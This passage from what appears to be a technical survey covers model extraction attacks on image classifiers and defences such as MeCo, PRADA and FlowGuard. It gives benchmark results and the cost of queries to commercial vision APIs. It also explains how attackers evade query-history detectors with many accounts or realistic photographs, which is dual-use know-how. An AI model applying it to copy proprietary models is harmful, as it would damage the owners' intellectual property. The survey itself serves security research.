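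The test images come from the same collection as the training images, so they resemble the training images about as closely as new images can. A customer's photographs, taken with a different camera or in poor light, could make the detector trigger many more random replies.

### Training the victim to resist copying

In Wang and colleagues' own defence, MeCo, a small network $h$ adds a random perturbation to every query before the victim classifies it, so no detector is needed. The perturbation depends on the image, and the victim and $h$ are trained together so that it does little harm to the classification of familiar images. The training does not keep the victim's output stable for other images, so the perturbation can change it considerably.

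New images from honest users will differ somewhat from the training data. The training therefore prepares for the worst distribution $\mu$ within a certain distance of the training distribution $\mu_0$, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation:

$$\min_{V,\,h}\;\; \max_{\mu\ \text{near}\ \mu_0}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\Big[\ell\big(V(x + h(x,\xi)),\, y\big)\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\Big[\big\|V(x + h(x,\xi)) - V(x)\big\|_1\Big]$$

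Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $\xi$ is random noise and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the training penalises changes to the probabilities. In practice, each round of training has three steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and shift them twice in directions that raise the victim's loss, while keeping them from all becoming alike.
2. Add the random perturbations.
3. Update the victim and $h$ so that the victim still classifies the images correctly and its probabilities barely change.

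Leaving out the worst-case shifts lowered the victim's accuracy by more than five points.

MeCo should work especially well against gradient estimation because it perturbs an image and its slightly altered copy differently. If this changes the loss by only 0.01, dividing by the step size of 0.001 produces an error of 10 in the measured slope, which can easily be much larger than the true slope.

The results fit this explanation. Against DFME, MeCo lowered the clone's accuracy from 87.36% to 51.68% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.72% to 29.57% on CIFAR-100. DFMS-HL doesn't estimate gradients, and its clones lost much less accuracy, falling from 84.67% to 76.86% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.57% to 59.30% on CIFAR-100. Dual Student and DisGUIDE also avoid gradient estimation, but Wang and colleagues did not test them. The MAZE result is weak evidence either way, because its clone reached only 45.17% on CIFAR-10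 without any defence.

MeCo reduces accuracy only slightly for honest users. The victim's accuracy fell from 94.91% to 94.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.71% to 75.36% on CIFAR-100. The probabilities changed by an average of 0.099 on CIFAR-10 and 0.312 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.0 for the poisoning defences. Training took 1.3 times as long, but answering queries was 17 to 172 times faster than with prediction poisoning or gradient redirection, which solve an optimisation problem for each reply.

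Wang and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the defence. DFME's clone on CIFAR-10 was even less accurate when it learned from top labels alone (41.23%) and when the attacker added random perturbations as well (25.79%). These are weak tests, since an informed attacker would more likely switch to DFMS-HL, whose clone reached 76.86% against the same defence with fewer than half as many queries. MeCo is also less effective when the queries resemble the victim's training data, because it then perturbs them less.

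*Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction* (2024) describes a successor to MeCo that perturbs the victim's weights during training. The training maximises these perturbations on simulated out-of-distribution images and minimises them on the real training images. Unlike MeCo, this method relies on a guess about what the attacker's queries will look like.

### Detecting an attack from its queries

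If a service can recognise an attack, it can also refuse to answer. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) examines the distances between one client's queries. Among ordinary queries these distances roughly follow a bell curve, whereas an attack that makes small changes to earlier images produces many distances of similar size. PRADA applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for a bell curve, and flags clients whose distances fail it. *FDINet* (2023) instead measures how far a query distorts the victim's internal activations, and uses this measure to find clients who are working together.

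Thesia and Suthar designed a defence against their own attack, DiMEx, which searches the latent space of an image generator. Their "hybrid stateful ensemble" makes two checks. In the first, several small models, each trained on part of the victim's data, classify the query, and the defence flags it if too few agree with the victim. The second tracks the victim's internal features $h_t$ over the most recent queries and averages the cosine similarity between successive steps $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. The average is positive when a search keeps moving in one direction.

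Thesia and Suthar tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against DiMEx alone:

| Defence | Attack success | Loss of accuracy for honest users | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | none | 12.4 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1% | 45.1 ms |
| Agreement check only | 55.4% | 0.8% | 13.8 ms |
| Direction check only | 41.2% | 0.5% | 12.9 ms |
| Both checks | 21.6% | 1.4% | 14.2 ms |

Using both checks together is clearly better than using either alone and adds less than two milliseconds. But the paper never defines attack success, so readers cannot infer the clone's accuracy from the fall to 21.6%.

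Thesia and Suthar's account of the direction check is also doubtful. They expect an average near zero for honest users, whose queries are independent, but independent queries give about −0.5, because a step towards a query far to the left is usually followed by a step back to the right. This should make honest users easier to distinguish from a steady search. However, DiMEx sends clouds of images scattered around each point, and successive steps within a cloud should reverse in the same way, so it is unclear what the check detects. Attacks like DisGUIDE, which draw each image from fresh noise, have no search path to detect. The agreement check suits these attacks better, because images on which two clones disagree will probably make the small models disagree too.

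An attacker can get around checks that follow a client's history by opening many accounts. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich et al., 2026) therefore checks each query on its own. It uses a normalizing flow, a reversible network that turns images into Gaussian noise and back, trained on legitimate data. Because the network is reversible, it can compute how probable an image is under the distribution it has learned. The service blocks any query whose log-probability falls below a threshold. In one illustration with a threshold of 5,000, five real images scored between about 8,500 and 16,900, and five MAZE images scored between about −1,500 and −1,350.

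Schwarzer and colleagues developed FlowGuard for intrusion detectors in energy networks, which often return only hard labels, but tested it on CIFAR-10. Each test used 200 attack queries and 200 real images, and the attack queries came from either one client or 100. The table gives the share of queries each method flagged.

| Queries | PRADA | FDINet | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE, one client | 84.0% | 54.5% | 96.5% |
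| MAZE, 100 clients | 0% | 50.0% | 96.5% |
| DisGUIDE, one client | 83.3% | 100% | 100% |
| DisGUIDE, 100 clients | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real images (false alarms) | 0% | 53.0% | 17.0% |

The design of the test makes PRADA's collapse almost automatic. When 100 clients share 200 queries, each sends two, which give only one distance, too little to judge the shape of a distribution. An attacker with a budget of 20 million queries would need ten million accounts to send only two from each. With 100 accounts, each would send 200,000 queries, and PRADA would have plenty of data. The test shows that PRADA depends on knowing which client sent each query, but it gives little indication of how many accounts a real attack would need.

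FDINet flagged MAZE's queries about as often as real images, so it could not distinguish them. Its scores separated DisGUIDE's queries from real images almost perfectly, and a better threshold would have avoided most of the false alarms in that case.

FlowGuard's weakness is that it blocks 17% of real images. If one query in a thousand came from an attacker, then out of a million queries FlowGuard would stop 965 malicious ones and about 170,000 honest ones. A stricter criterion for blocking would spare more honest users but let more attack queries through. Schwarzer and colleagues ran each test once and did not measure how well a clone could learn from the queries that pass. They also note that models of this kind sometimes rate unrelated images as more probable than their own training data, as is known to happen with SVHN and CIFAR-10. An attacker who sends real photographs, or images from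 a good pre-trained generator, might therefore get past the filter.

### Whether a useful model can be protected

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, who compared extraction with active learning, are usually credited with the argument that nobody can prevent the extraction of a useful model. Even a perfect detector has to let honest queries through, so an attacker who sends the same inputs as honest users will get the same answers. Any answers accurate enough to be worth paying for are also accurate enough to train on.

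Adding noise to the answers slows the attacker down without changing this conclusion. Suppose a service with two classes gives the wrong label with probability $\rho$, independently for each query. If the attacker counts a reply for the correct class as 1 and a reply for the other as −1, the average reply is $1 - 2\rho$. Random variation in the average of $n$ replies shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to

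$$\frac{1}{(1 - 2\rho)^2}$$

At $\rho = 0.1$ the attacker needs about 1.6 times as many queries, and at $\rho = 0.4$ about 25 times as many. The replies contain no information only at $\rho = 0.5$, where they are also useless to honest users.

The argument applies only to attackers who can supply inputs like those of honest users. Data-free attackers use a generator because they lack such inputs. A service can therefore answer synthetic images at random and real ones correctly, as MisGUIDE tries to do, without contradicting the argument. Such a defence may defeat a particular data-free attack, but someone with suitable photographs can still copy the model. MeCo protects less well against realistic queries, as one would expect from the argument. As image generators improve, synthetic queries will become harder to separate from real ones, at least for everyday subjects.

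It also assumes that the errors are independent and that the attacker can make enough queries. A service could make repeated queries useless by giving the same wrong answer each time it receives the same image. The number of queries then needed to extract a given model is largely unknown. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that current theory cannot quantify the limits of extraction under different constraints.

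The number of queries matters because each one costs money. Lee and colleagues put the price of image classification in 2018 at about $1 to $10 per thousand queries. At those prices, a 64-fold increase from 300 to 19,200 queries would bring the total cost to at most $192, which would be unlikely to deter anyone from copying a digit classifier. An attack that already needs 20 million queries costs $20,000 to $200,000, and noise that multiplies the number of queries by 25 would raise the cost to between $500,000 and $5 million. Many thieves would then find it cheaper to collect and label their own data.

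Some defences make querying the model take more computation. With calibrated proof of work, for example, a client must solve a computational puzzle before receiving an answer. Wang and colleagues object that this only delays an attacker who is willing to spend more time and money. If Chandrasekaran and colleagues are right, every defence that keeps the model useful has the same limit, and the owner can only try to make copying cost more than the model is worth.

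## What benchmark results show about real services

Whether copying a model costs more than the model is worth depends largely on the price of a query. Rosenthal and colleagues estimated that 20 million queries would cost up to $100,000, relying on the 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues. Cloud companies now charge much less.

### The price of 20 million queries

The table uses list prices for labelling the contents of a photograph, from AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* (July 2026), Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* (September 2025) and Oracle (March 2025). The costs are for an attacker who sends all the queries in one month, since Amazon and Google give monthly volume discounts.

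| Service | 20 million queries | 8 million | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 estimate, half a cent each | $100,000 | $40,000 | $500 |
| Google | $22,500 | $10,500 | $149 |
| Amazon | $13,200 | $6,000 | $100 |
| Oracle | $5,000 | $2,000 | $25 |

At Amazon, for example, 20 million queries cost $13,200, made up of $1,000 for the first million, $3,200 for the next four million and $9,000 for the other 15 million. The largest budget now costs between 5% and 23% of the old estimate. Recent price cuts explain little of the difference, since 20 million queries would have cost $14,200 at the earlier rates listed in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%* (2021).

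These are prices for general services, and the owner of a specialised classifier may charge more. Amazon also hosts customers' own models for $4 an hour, and in one of its examples a machine processes about 10,000 images an hour. At that rate, 20 million queries would occupy one machine for 83 days and cost the owner $8,000 in hosting fees, so the owner would almost certainly notice the traffic.

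### Buying labels instead

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, compare the cost of an attack with the cost of training a model honestly. They calculate that labeling the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 by hand costs $2,000 to $2,400, and treat the images themselves as free because anyone can collect them from the web. So an attack with 20 million queries saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012, which is half of Oracle's price, the lowest in the table.

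Newer attacks come closer to breaking even. DisGUIDE needed 3.13 million queries to match DFME's 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would cost about $780 at Oracle, $2,700 at Amazon and $4,700 at Google. But for roughly the same money, someone could label enough data to train a classifier with about 95% accuracy without stealing a model.

The comparison is different for an attacker who has suitable photographs. Shafran and colleagues trained clones on part of the victim's own training set and found that soft labels, top labels and the true labels worked almost equally well. They conclude that the victim is only a "labeling oracle", and not necessarily the cheapest one. But they put human labelling through Amazon at four cents an image, while Amazon's classifier charges a tenth of a cent. Labelling 60,000 photographs would therefore cost $60 with the classifier and $2,400 with human labellers.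 This makes their cost argument weak against attacks that use real images, though it remains strong against data-free ones.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Truong and colleagues, a clone trained on photographs from CIFAR-100 reached 93.5% accuracy, and one trained on synthetic images reached 88.1%. At Amazon's prices, the queries for the first clone would cost $50 and those for the second $13,200. The cheaper attack requires photographs that resemble the victim's data.

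Shafran and colleagues also measured how much outside queries help an attacker who already has some of the victim's training images. Without outside queries, the clone reached 79.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the training set and 92.09% with half. Adding other images raised accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training set, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it. The comparison between sources of extra images was unequal, because photographs and noise could only bring the total number of queries up to the size of the training set, while DFME had 20 million queries.

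These calculations all measure a clone's value by its accuracy. Tests of Dual Student showed that a model trained without copying the victim is less useful than a clone to an attacker who wants to fool the victim with adversarial examples.

The price of queries also stops mattering when the model runs on the attacker's own device. If a phone classifies 100 images a second, 20 million queries take a little over two days. DisGUIDE's computation is also modest: a run with 8 million queries took about 11 hours on a server with ordinary graphics cards. An attacker who can read the model's file doesn't need to query it, so data-free attacks matter here mainly for models that the owner has encrypted or locked inside protected hardware.

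### How researchers test their attacks

Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers that propose ways to copy a model's behaviour and studied the 47 that attack image classifiers. They sorted these by what the attacker has to work with:

- **Data.** The attacker may have data like the victim's training set, other data on the same subject, unrelated data or none.
- **Replies.** The victim may return top labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients.
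- **Architecture.** The clone's architecture may be the same as the victim's or different.

This gives 24 combinations, and Oliynyk and colleagues consider two attacks comparable only if they fall under the same combination. No combination has more than 11 papers, more than half have at most three, and a quarter have none. Few papers define what their attacker knows, so Oliynyk and colleagues mostly had to infer it from the experiments.

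Even attacks with the same combination may not be comparable. The review's looser definition of "data-free" groups DFMS-HL with DisGUIDE, although DFMS-HL's best clone depended on photographs and DisGUIDE used none. The review also leaves pre-training out of its categories, because papers rarely mention it. Only seven of the 47 papers say whether the victim started from pre-trained weights, and only 18 say whether the clone did.

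The papers use a narrow range of test data, with CIFAR-10 appearing in 38 of them and CIFAR-100 in eight. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 150,528. Larger images make gradients harder to estimate. With one random direction, the typical cosine similarity between the estimated and the true gradient falls from $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$ to $1/\sqrt{150528} \approx 0.0026$, and the attacker would need 49 times as many directions to compensate.

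Attacks with two clones avoid this problem because they compute the generator's gradient exactly. Their generators must still find useful images in a far larger space, and having more classes makes this even harder. Oliynyk and colleagues calculate that data-free attacks with query budgets in the millions already use at least 100 queries for every image in the victim's training set. They leave open whether such attacks would scale to high-resolution images, and doubt that the attacks currently threaten models for complex tasks.

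The victim and clone also tend to come from the same architecture family. ResNet-34 is the most common victim and ResNet-18 the most common clone, and DFME, Dual Student and DisGUIDE all use this pair. DFME did much worse with clones from other families, and an attacker who does not know the victim's architecture would choose a clone from the same family only by luck.

### Costs and choices outside the query budget

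Truong and colleagues left the queries spent on finding good settings out of their budget, but these could be expensive. Five trial runs of 20 million queries each would cost about $25,000 at Oracle, $38,000 at Amazon and $102,000 at Google. An attacker could instead tune the attack on a victim model they trained themselves, where queries are free, and hope that the same settings work on the real service. The failed attempt to reproduce MAZE on CIFAR-10 suggests that settings matter enough to make this risky.

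Tuning also requires a way to measure success, which an attacker without test images lacks. Rosenthal and colleagues chose how many stored batches to replay by comparing clones on the test set. This choice had little effect, since accuracy stayed between 92.3% and 93.7% for one to five batches. Choosing when to stop the attack can matter far more, because accuracy can swing widely as it runs.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers state everything the attacker knows, including any pre-trained models, and count validation images labelled by the victim as part of the query budget. They also recommend comparing each attack with rivals that work under the same conditions, testing each component separately, reporting both accuracy and fidelity, and publishing code and negative results. Measuring success with adversarial examples needs an agreed standard too, because the largest permitted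 change to a pixel ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across the 12 papers that measured it.

They would also like to see tests on real services, but they see two difficulties. Copying a company's model may damage its intellectual property even when the purpose is scientific, and an outsider cannot measure everything researchers can in a laboratory. For instance, the provider may change the model during the test.

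### Attacks on live services

In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and Pang (2023) attacked commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ that recognise emotions in faces. They queried the services with real photographs and trained the clones from random weights. With about 12,000 photographs from one collection, the clone agreed with Amazon's service on 64% of test images and with Microsoft's on 84%. At Amazon's current price for face analysis, the queries would cost about $12.

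The choice of photographs also affected the results here. Clones agreed with Amazon's service most often on a set of posed, exaggerated expressions, but a clone trained on that set did not work well on other faces.

The clone's architecture mattered less than laboratory results suggest. AlexNet did much worse than the others, but the remaining convolutional networks performed similarly, and ResNets of different sizes differed by less than 0.6 points on Amazon's service. DFME's sensitivity to the clone's architecture may therefore come from training on synthetic images rather than from model stealing in general.

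Liang and colleagues also tested whether selecting queries carefully works better than choosing them at random. Picking photographs that covered the clone's feature space never improved agreement by as much as one point and often reduced it. They also altered photographs to bring them near the clone's decision boundaries, much as some hard-label attacks do with synthetic images. With about 2,000 queries, this raised agreement with Amazon's service from 45% to about 50% on one collection of faces, but lowered agreement with Face++ from 48% to 45% on another. Orekondy and colleagues had found a similarly small benefit when their attack chose among ImageNet photographs. An attacker with real images apparently gains little from choosing queries by confidence or uncertainty, though emotion recognition is only one task.

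None of these attacks trained a generator. Liang and colleagues say that real services reject images of random noise, which would obstruct a data-free attack from the start, but they report no experiment on this. The claim is plausible for face analysis, because a service that finds no face returns no emotion label, and the attacker learns nothing from the reply. The web service that DaST copied was a digit classifier from a tutorial and did not present this obstacle.

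In an experiment, Shafran and colleagues modified victim models to return invented but consistent answers whenever the original model had low confidence in an image. This hurt attackers with few real training images most, including those who used DFME's synthetic queries. Their clones were about as accurate as they would have been without the extra queries, or less accurate. Data-free attacks thus work only if the victim's answers to strange images reflect how it classifies ordinary ones.

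Many models are also out of reach because they don't accept outside queries. This was true of most deployed models in a survey that Oliynyk and colleagues cite. The second most common answer was that users could send unlimited queries, while some services allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000.

Tests on other kinds of data are scarcer. Liang and colleagues copied commercial services that classify text as positive or negative, and pre-training the clone made a large difference. One clone agreed with Amazon's service on 84.5% of film reviews when it started from a pre-trained language model and on 36.4% when it started from random weights. These attacks also used real text. Oliynyk and colleagues consider work outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate such work.

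### Models trained on rare data

The case for data-free attacks is strongest for models trained on private data that has no public substitute. Shafran and colleagues accept that medical data is an exception to their cost argument because it is expensive to collect and label. If a specialist charged $5 to label an image, 60,000 labels would cost $300,000. An attack with 20 million queries would cost less than that if each query cost under 1.5 cents, which is ten times Google's highest price for labelling a photograph.

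An attacker may not need to copy the whole model. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment in which a clone of only some of the victim's classes scored higher than a clone of all of them made with the same number of queries. Using fewer queries makes such attacks cheaper and harder to notice among ordinary traffic.

The usual benchmarks do not test this case well. They use images of digits, clothes, animals and road signs, and data is scarce only because the rules forbid the attacker to use photographs that anyone can download. Scans and industrial images are often larger, and the differences between their classes may be much subtler. Data-free attacks in this field also need to do better than KnockoffNets, whose clone of the eye-disease classifier kept 0.82 of the victim's accuracy. At Amazon's price for ordinary photographs, the queries for that clone would cost $60.
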